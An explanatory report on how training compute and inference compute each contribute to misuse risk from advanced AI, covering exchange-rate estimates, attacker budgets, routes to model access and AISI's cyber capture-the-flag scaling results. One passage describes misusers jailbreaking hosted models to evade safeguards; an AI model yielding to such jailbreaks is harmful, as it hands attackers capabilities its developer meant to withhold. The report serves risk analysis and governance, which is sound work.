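# Training compute and inference compute as sources of misuse risk from advanced AI

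## What training and inference compute are, and what misuse requires

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses, once, to create an AI model. Inference compute is the amount someone uses each time they run the finished model. Engineers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. More of either tends to make an AI system better at hard tasks, including dangerous ones such as breaking into a company's network or planning the production of a biological weapon. A person who wants to do harm with AI may therefore need a model that someone has trained with a very large amount of compute, enough money to run an existing model for a long time, or both. The difference matters to governments and companies because controlling a few giant training runs requires different measures from controlling how millions of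 people run models.

### From weights to answers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the model trillions of tokens (units of text that average about three quarters of an English word) and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by rewarding useful answers, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and having it practise on problems with checkable solutions. The computation used in both stages counts as training compute. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

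A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the weights, so inference compute grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering, which lets the models use more tokens to produce a better answer. Long tasks usually also need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, a model can run a program, read the error message and correct the code, repeating this for hours if the user allows it.

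Testers normally stop such a run at a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt. For programming and computer-security tasks, *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a rough scale of thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's.

How do these amounts compare with the cost of training? The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the lifetime compute of a model as a sum, leaving out the constants:

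total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the pre-training data, d the number of questions that users put to the model and I the number of tokens in each answer. Ord's rough values for a model comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, are 10¹² for N, 10¹³ for D and 10³ for I. Pre-training then comes to 10²⁵ and a single answer to 10¹⁵, so running the model overtakes pre-training only after users have asked about ten billion questions. N appears in both terms, so a model with more weights takes more compute both to train and to run.

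A misuser with a single target has to supply compute only for the last term of the sum, because the developer has already supplied it for N × D. Since d is tiny in this case, I can be huge. On Ord's figures, a model could write trillions of tokens in answer to one question without appreciably raising the lifetime total, though that much output may not help the misuser.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

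Researchers call the practice test-time scaling, which *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines as improving a fixed model by using more computation at inference. There are two basic ways to do this.

In serial use, the whole compute budget goes into one long attempt, in which the model explores, detects mistakes, revises and continues. In parallel use, the same budget is divided among many shorter attempts, each starting from scratch without access to the others' work. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a separate category for models that adjust the length of their own reasoning to the difficulty of the task, though for whoever supplies the compute this is another way to lengthen a single attempt. People often combine serial and parallel use by running several long attempts side by side.

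If parallel attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If it succeeds one time in ten thousand, that chance is about 1%. If the model lacks something the task requires, p is zero and no number of attempts helps.

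A person or program also has to identify the attempt that worked. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the usual procedure as sampling multiple independent answers and trying to select the best, for instance by taking the most common one. Selection can be easy for computer code, because each program can be run to see whether it works, but testing a laboratory protocol may take weeks of physical work.

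### OpenAI's o1

Which kind of compute matters more became a pressing question on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a reasoning model named o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. One chart varied the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. The other varied the compute o1 used to answer the exam questions. In both, accuracy rose steadily with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor.

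OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers and chose among them. The rise from 74% to 93% came from parallel inference alone, since the weights were the same. The jump from 12% to 74% is harder to divide between training and inference, because o1 had both extra training and longer reasoning.

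Results from a programming contest show how selecting among a model's answers affects its score. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many more candidates than that, used a set of tests to choose 50, and scored 213 points. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection strategy because the contest's grading in effect served to identify the good answers.

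Before 2024, people had already tried running models for longer, but it had not worked very well. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), credits reinforcement learning with making models better able to use extra inference. So the benefit of a large token budget depends partly on training that somebody has already done.

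Most rules for advanced AI at that time used training compute to determine which models needed scrutiny. Ord pointed out that a model below a training compute threshold might, with enough inference, perform like one above it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also warned that the assumptions behind such rules may be breaking down. How much inference it takes to make up for a given amount of missing training is a disputed empirical question.

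### Inference inside training

Developers use some inference compute to build better models rather than to serve users. Ord distinguishes this inference-during-training from inference-at-deployment. For example, a developer can have a reasoning model attempt thousands of proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass verification, and add them to the training data for the next model.

Ord's clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go in 2017. It began as a network with random weights. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, each running thousands of times to search ahead through possible moves. Search made the play much stronger but required much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict, in one step, the move that the network with search would choose, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days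 and 4.9 million games, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was still 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it inherits some of the other's ability. This replaces compute spent on every use with compute spent once. Anyone with the weights could get the 3,055 points with a single pass per move, while the 2,130 points on top required extra compute in every game. Ord is unsure whether repeated rounds of distillation would carry language models nearly as far. However far they go, inference compute that a developer spends during training counts as training compute for misuse, because its benefits end up in the weights and everyone who can access the model gets them without spending that compute again.

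### Ceiling, access and frequency

Suppose a new model can find a way into a well-defended network using $100,000 of inference, and no earlier model could do it at any price. The limit on what AI can do has risen. If the price then drops to $100, that limit stays the same, but many more people can afford the attack, and the few who could afford it before can now do it a thousand times as often. Whether training or inference matters more may differ between these two changes, so we need to ask separately what determines the most dangerous thing a model can do, who can get it to do that, and how often they can.

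Goemans and colleagues distinguish the most that AI models can do from what people can easily access. They argue that as easily accessible capabilities improve, more people become capable of dangerous things. They are answering the objection that the underlying model still limits what any amount of inference or scaffolding can achieve, and that the most striking demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. They accept that frontier models may well remain the most capable.

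People who try to put numbers on the risk divide it in a similar way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Across nine attack scenarios no single factor accounted for most of the added risk, although the figures are tentative and the paper advises against basing decisions on them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm:

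E[harm] = s · (q ⊙ N₀ ⊙ P ⊙ H)

Each symbol stands for a list with one entry per pathway to harm, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. N₀ is the number of opportunities that exist without AI, q is the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible relative to that baseline, P is the probability of success, and H is the harm per success. The list s weights each pathway by how exposed it is under a given way of releasing the model, and the dot sums the weighted entries across pathways.

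Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any one of them is zero. Cheap inference adds no risk on a pathway where no model can succeed, nor does a highly capable model that no hostile actor can access. The probability of success bears on more than one question, however, because it also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works one time in a thousand is unlikely to succeed for someone who can pay for ten attempts, but almost certain to succeed at least once for someone who can pay for a million.

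### Lone people, criminal groups and states

Misusers differ first of all in money, staff and patience. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scale for these from earlier work by the research organisation RAND. The scale describes the most that each class of attacker could bring to one operation.

| Misuser | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
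| Lone amateur | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| Lone professional | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal group | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| State, standard operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| State, top priority | 1,000 | several years | $1 billion |

The largest budget is a million times the smallest. RAND designed the scale for attackers who steal from AI companies, and its criminal class also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adapts the scale to people who use AI against third parties, but only for cyberattacks. Somebody making a biological weapon would also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so they could do less with the same budget.

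All three kinds of misuser exist, and the categories overlap. In September 2026, the trade publication CyberScoop reported on a review in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described misuse it had disrupted. The cases included an espionage campaign aligned with Russia, breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and a software exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates.

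### Five routes to a model

A misuser also needs access to a model, and how they get it determines who pays for the inference and who can cut it off.

The simplest way to get access to a model for misuse is through a normal account. The model runs on the provider's machines, the customer pays a subscription or a price per token, and the provider can monitor requests, refuse them or close the account. These controls have limited effect because much harmful work looks like ordinary programming or biology when it arrives one request at a time. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team catalogued 13,873 observations of malicious activity in a report on the misuse of generally available models.

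The model will refuse some requests. A misuser may then try to evade the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. The provider still runs the model and can notice the attempt. If it doesn't, the misuser has the provider's strongest public model and as much inference as the account allows. Goemans and colleagues think this combination could bring out abilities the developer never found in testing.

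A misuser who steals another customer's password or access key can run the model under that customer's name and at that customer's expense. One person could then use inference compute on the scale of a company until someone notices the charges.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A misuser therefore needs no account with the developer, and can run the model on private or rented chips, remove its safeguards and work without the developer seeing. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The misuser still has to pay for inference, and Ord argues that open-weight models become less dangerous the more inference they need to perform well.

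The last route is to steal the weights of a closed model, the crime for which RAND first drew up its scale of attackers. A successful thief permanently has a model that its developer meant to keep under control. The thief avoids the cost of training but still needs chips and money to run the model. Ord notes that running it at the scale on which companies run their leading models would cost far more than training it did.

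## How far inference can replace training, in theory and in benchmark statistics

A misuser who can only get a weaker model may try to compensate by running it for longer. Researchers describe how well this works with an exchange rate, the amount of extra inference compute that makes up for a given amount of missing training compute. They usually count both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At an exchange rate of 1.5, for example, a user has to multiply inference compute by about 30 to match a model trained with ten times as much compute. The rate may hold only up to a point, beyond which more inference doesn't help.

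### Search and training in a board game

Some of the figures that people quote today come from experiments with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned by playing against themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did, and searched possible continuations before each move.

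To compare the two kinds of compute, Jones took networks saved at different stages of training on the 9×9 board and let each one search between 1 and 512 positions per move. With each tenfold increase in training, a network needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Increasing search tenfold therefore improved play about as much as increasing training sevenfold.

Jones had expected inference to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones suggested that this substitution works because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Similarly, a misuser with one target has only one case to solve.

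The trade-off between training and inference compute had limits even in Hex. Each network's gain from search started slowly, rose steeply and then plateaued. The experiment's largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred million times less than GPT-4-level models. A Hex program also always has the rules and a way to check who has won, but someone planning an attack with a language model can't count on having an equivalent of either.

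### Curves of equal capability

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined how far inference compute can replace training compute for several techniques, including some for language models. Their results can be pictured as a graph with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, where a line joins all the combinations that give the same performance. The line looks like an L with a sloping corner. Along the slope, a model with less training can reach the same performance by using more inference. Towards the left the line becomes vertical, because a model with still less training can't reach that performance however much inference compute it uses. Towards the right it becomes flat, because more training no longer saves any inference.

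How far inference compute can replace training compute depends on the technique. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the largest exchange between the two that Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique. The table lists these exchanges in orders of magnitude, and its last column divides one figure by the other.

| Technique | Training | Inference | Inference per order of training |
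|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search, as in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing unimportant weights) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

Repeated attempts matter most for misuse because anyone who can run a model can make them. If checking each attempt takes a lot of resources, further attempts stop helping at about 28 times the normal inference, which matches the effect of ten times the training. If a program can check attempts using few resources, it takes more inference to match a given increase in training, but the gains continue much further, with a million times the inference matching a thousand times the training. Villalobos and Atkinson didn't expect many economically important tasks to allow this kind of checking,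 but they named hacking as a possible exception.

Techniques can be combined, but those that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations could replace at most two to three orders of magnitude of training compute where checking answers takes a lot of resources.

Developers and misusers have reasons to choose different points on these curves. A developer with millions of customers pays for training and for all their inference. Epoch AI calculates that if α orders of magnitude of inference replace β orders of magnitude of training, such a developer minimises its total compute by spending a share α/(α + β) of it on training. That share is half if one order of magnitude of inference replaces one of training, and two thirds if it takes two. Someone attacking one target with an already trained model has no reason to stop at the amount of inference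 that suits the developer. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted that developers would set up their public models for cheap, short runs, and that the same models could do substantially more for the few people willing to pay for longer ones.

### Ord's rule and the 10,000-fold example

Ord turned these findings into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

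The 0.7 figure is within the range from the earlier work, in which ten times more inference compute often helped as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, or about 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that then gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That is four orders of magnitude more inference, which at a rate of 0.7 equals 2.8 orders of magnitude more training. The model should perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. The result would be 10²⁶ at a rate of 0.5 and 10²⁸ at a rate of 1.

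The sources behind the rule don't agree exactly either. In a later essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord interprets Jones's results, and those of Villalobos and Atkinson, to mean that matching 100 times the training compute requires about 1,000 times the inference compute. Jones's own rate gives 15 × 15, or 225 times. At that rate the model in the example would reach 10²⁷·⁴. But the Hex networks never searched more than 512 positions, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the minimum, so Jones didn't test an increase of four orders of magnitude even in Hex.

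Ord qualified the example by noting that many ways of using extra inference reach plateaus that no amount of it can pass, so most of a 100,000-fold increase for a GPT-4-level model might be wasted. Ord also saw developers raising the plateaus quickly, citing o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini had different training, so the comparison doesn't show that one fixed model can benefit from a 10,000-fold increase.

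*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the argument, keeps the example but adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Four orders of magnitude is at or past the edge of that range. The revision also adds that someone who steals a model and needs it only for a few difficult tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can spend heavily on each, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

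### The compute in one attack

Comparing the inference a serious attack would need with the model's training requires the constants that Ord's sum for lifetime compute left out. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual values as about 6 FLOP per weight for each token in training and about 2 FLOP per weight for each token when the model runs. Training takes three times as much per token because, after each prediction, the chips also work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change.

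Take Ord's rough figures for a model comparable to GPT-4, 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens, and an attack that uses 100 million tokens:

training ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

attack ≈ 2 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The training run took 300,000 times as much compute as the attack. A thousand such attacks would still use only a three-hundredth of it.

The figure for the attack is too low if the model has to process a long text, because it compares each new token with the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a formula for this extra compute, which grows with the length of the text. For a hypothetical model of this size with 100 layers, each 30,000 numbers wide, it would double the compute per token at around 330,000 tokens of text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the compute needed.

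The same arithmetic applied to Ord's example shows how much compute a misuser might save. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* describes the standard recipe for pre-training as 20 tokens of data per weight. A model trained this way with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion weights. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, 10,000 times the inference is 10 million tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a 10²⁷ FLOP model takes some 500 million times as much. If the rule held that far, a person who needed a single answer would get the quality of the larger model with a tiny fraction of its training compute, but a company that needed half a billion answers would save no compute.

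### Repeated attempts and the targets that never give way

When extra inference goes into separate attempts, results can plateau simply because the model has no chance of succeeding against some targets. If a model succeeds against a target in a fraction p of runs, its chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.2%, that chance is 86% over 1,000 runs, but with p at zero it stays at zero. More training can help in both cases. It may raise p above zero, and if it raises p from 0.2% to 2%, 100 runs achieve about what took 1,000 before.

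However, nobody knows p for a new target, and a benchmark average is a poor substitute. Suppose testers measure an average success rate of 0.2% per run over many targets. If every target had that rate, an attacker making 1,000 runs against each would break into 86% of them. The average would also be 0.2% if the model succeeded 2% of the time against one target in ten and never against the rest. The attacker would then break into nearly all of the vulnerable tenth, and even a billion runs per target would not raise the total above 10%.

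Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, the share of problems a model solves at least once rises towards 1 − π₀ as attempts increase, where π₀ is the share it never solves. The simple formula with an average p gives only an upper bound on the share solved. Progress towards the limit can also be slow. In one common model of how difficulty varies across problems, the remaining failures shrink in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts and α depends on how many very hard problems there are. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more attempts reduce the failures only tenfold.

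Two misusers with the same model and budget may have very different chances of success. A criminal group that will accept any victim can spread its attempts across many targets and profit from the easy ones, while a state that wants to get into one particular network is limited by the value of p for that network.

The attacker also has to find the successes. If each run has a 0.2% chance of success (p = 0.2%), a thousand runs would produce about two successes and 998 failures. In hacking, a program can often find the successes, but testing a thousand laboratory procedures one after another, at a week each, would take about 19 years.

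A vote among the answers would almost certainly discard one that appears once in 500 runs. Bay and Yearick find that the result of such a vote settles within a few dozen attempts. If the most common answer is wrong, further attempts only make it win more reliably. Theory also suggests that a judge helps least on hard tasks, where a weaker model most needs help. In the simplified mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

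Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers that a model produces. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports a programming experiment in which the judge had the correct tests for each problem. The pass rate levelled off at 86.7% as the judge chose among more attempts, and it also levelled off when the model reasoned for longer without feedback. Strategies that gave the model outside feedback as it worked reached 100%. Running a program can reveal an error that the model would never have noticed by rereading its own text, which gives it no new information. Hacking constantly provides this kind of feedback, so a plateau on written exam questions may be a poor guide to what a model can do when it can try something on a computer and see what happens.

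### What published benchmark results show

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) estimates how much inference compute can substitute for training compute in recent language models. It combines published test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement with limits on training compute.

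The main comparisons used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; the 2025 AIME; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields; and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by how many tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. A second version also grouped models by training compute, in steps of half an order of magnitude from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP.

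Scores rose with the number of tokens, but each additional token added less, and eventually scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release instead, newer ones scored higher for the same number of tokens and generally reached their best scores at larger budgets. Additional tokens brought diminishing returns within every period, and the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

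Returns to inference compute diminish, but a misuser who can pay for ten times as much still gets a clear improvement. Ord finds that, on a variety of benchmarks, 100 times more inference raises reasoning models' scores from about 20% to about 80%, with each tenfold increase adding a similar amount. Returns to training compute also diminish. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) points out that if the two kinds of compute multiply each other, as Villalobos and Atkinson proposed, returns to both diminish in the same way.

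The plateaus in this study are weaker evidence than they look. A score can't exceed 100%, so any curve has to flatten near the top. More importantly, each band contains a different mix of models, so the curves don't show how one model's score changes as it is allowed more tokens. Some of the models that use the most tokens may just be inefficient. In most half-years, the model that used the most tokens did not get the best score. The best model might well have improved with more tokens.

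### Checking the figure of 1.4

Ruiloba Portilla calculated the exchange rate from where two of the curves cross 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached that score with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude and concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

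The two token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. A difference of 1.4 would require 2.8 million tokens for the models with less training. By the published counts, inference replaces training somewhat more easily than the article concludes, and at almost exactly the rate Jones found in Hex. The match with Hex may well be chance, since the number comes from one score on one benchmark. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about one order of magnitude more tokens to match those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

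Counting tokens instead of compute probably also makes inference look like a worse substitute than it is. A model with more training usually has more weights, so each token takes more compute. Ord notes that under the standard recipe, ten times the training compute means about three times the weights. If the models in the comparison followed that recipe, 14.4 times as many tokens from the smaller ones would take only about 4.5 times the compute. Developers keep the sizes of most leading models secret, so outsiders can't correct for this properly. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure.

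Part of the advantage of the heavily trained models may come from two extra years of research rather than from training compute. Models with more training compute are often newer, and developers had better data and methods by the time they trained them. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by release date, but had too few to group them by both at once. For most closed models, the training compute is also an outsider's estimate, with enough uncertainty to change the exchange rate.

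### Two models from the same day

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same date, which makes them a better test. The larger model has 117 billion weights, compared with 21 billion for the smaller one, and took about nine times as much compute to train. But the larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its weights for each token and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so they use roughly similar amounts of compute per token.

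Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from longer reasoning depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses software tools while dealing with a simulated customer. In general, the larger model gained more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks. Each model's gain on a benchmark is calculated from only two points, the low and high settings for reasoning effort, so a ratio like 5.15 is very rough.

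If the pattern is real, inference replaces training less well on hard tasks, because a model with less training also gains less from each additional token. This fits the theory in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. Ruiloba Portilla says at one point that substitution works best on harder and longer tasks, but bases this on larger models gaining more per token there, which supports the opposite conclusion.

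All these numbers are seriously limited as evidence about misuse because the benchmarks are mostly science, mathematics and programming questions with checkable answers, and none involves attacking a defended network or producing a biological agent. Ruiloba Portilla also leaves out repeated attempts with a check on each. Villalobos and Atkinson found that this method allows inference compute to replace training compute over by far the widest range. Tests that give one fixed model a larger token budget on hacking tasks avoid several of these difficulties.

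### Reinforcement learning has a different rate

Most of the estimates so far compare inference with pre-training. Reinforcement learning seems to be a much less efficient use of compute. Ord compared the slopes of the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. Later models fit the pattern. For example, o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to do equally well.

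By this estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth a roughly threefold increase in inference compute, whereas a tenfold increase in pre-training compute is worth more than a tenfold increase in inference compute. Two models with the same total training compute could therefore differ considerably in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that the slopes are based on few data points and that better algorithms have probably raised the returns to reinforcement learning since then. It agrees that on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, using more inference often seems more efficient.

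In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also tried to estimate how much of a reasoning model's gains came from extra training and how much from longer answers. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably developed from. For each benchmark, Ord estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would have done with answers as short as its predecessor's, and attributed the rest of its lead to longer reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gains on GPQA Diamond, 82% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 92% on a practice version of the AIME.

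As Ord explains, the earlier model had not had the reinforcement learning that makes such long answers useful, so those percentages don't mean that letting it write 30 times as much would have produced most of the gain.

### Cheap improvements and unreachable tasks

Some methods improve a trained model while adding very little training or inference compute. In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reported that certain enhancements after training improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost of training. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look up passages from standard pre-training data while they answered. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, this helped about as much as five times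 more pre-training. An estimate of what a model can do without tools can therefore be too low once somebody adds search and other tools.

Developers can also train with heavy inference in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* fitted formulas to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion weights, to find the best way to divide fixed compute budgets for training and for repeated attempts. The best results came from training a much smaller model on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per weight, because each attempt then uses less compute and the same budget allows more attempts. Ruiloba Portilla finds developers moving in this direction, with models shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the standard recipe. A misuser therefore needs less and less compute to run a model with a given amount of training compute many times.

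Better models also need fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The reduction reflects improvements of every kind in models and methods, so it doesn't show how much inference additional training compute alone would save. But someone with a fixed inference budget could get results in December that would have taken more than eight times as many tokens in April.

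For some tasks, inference can't replace training. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do things they could not do before with any amount of inference, such as many of the long software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR uses. Training can't always replace inference either. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe tasks on which larger models barely improve until they write out their reasoning, and then improve sharply.

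## Experiments that give the same model a larger budget for cyberattack tasks

The most direct way to find out what inference compute adds is to let a finished model work for longer. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described such an experiment, which AISI ran with Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack. They tested models released before and during November 2025 on tasks from the two organisations' private collections.

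### Fifty million tokens per attempt

AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a program can check immediately. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, including both the text the model read and the text it wrote. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time, AISI added a tool that condensed the history of a long run so the model could keep track of it. Instead of a token limit, Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action by the model and the response to it.

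Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds between five and six points. Gaining another five or six points would mean doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens.

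AISI paid around $10 on average for an attempt with the 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. A lone amateur with $1,000, the smallest budget on RAND's scale of attackers, could pay for about 100 attempts at AISI's average cost.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by AISI researchers, examined whether models' success rates had stopped rising by 50 million tokens. It used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task. It compared each model's success rate at 50 million tokens with its rate at half that budget, and counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten curves was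 flat, so the tests show what these models can do with 50 million tokens, but not the most they could do.

### Cost per success

An attacker who can retry cares more about the cost of a success than about the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this cost as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attack works one time in fifty and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 2% success rate makes the model look weak. The measure suits attackers who can choose among many systems, retry without consequences and get by with an occasional success.

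The cost per success follows a U-shaped curve as the budget per attempt increases. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually it rises again, because in most of the attempts still running the model has made a fatal mistake, gone down a dead end or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges. The invented figures below illustrate it for 100 attempts that each use their whole budget.

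| Budget per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 | 1 | $200 |
| $5 | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| $10 | $1,000 | 25 | $40 |
| $20 | $2,000 | 30 | $67 |

Raising the budget per attempt from $10 to $20 costs another $1,000 and yields five more successes, at $200 each. An attacker who will accept any victim could instead spend that $1,000 on 100 new $10 attempts and expect 25 successes. Someone who wants to get into one particular network may have to spend more per attempt than the budget that gives the lowest cost per success, because no number of $10 attempts will breach a target that takes $15 of work.

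*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives another reason to start again late in a run. It followed four AI systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving throughout, but after a certain point, each additional token produced more improvement when used on a fresh attempt than when used to continue the old one.

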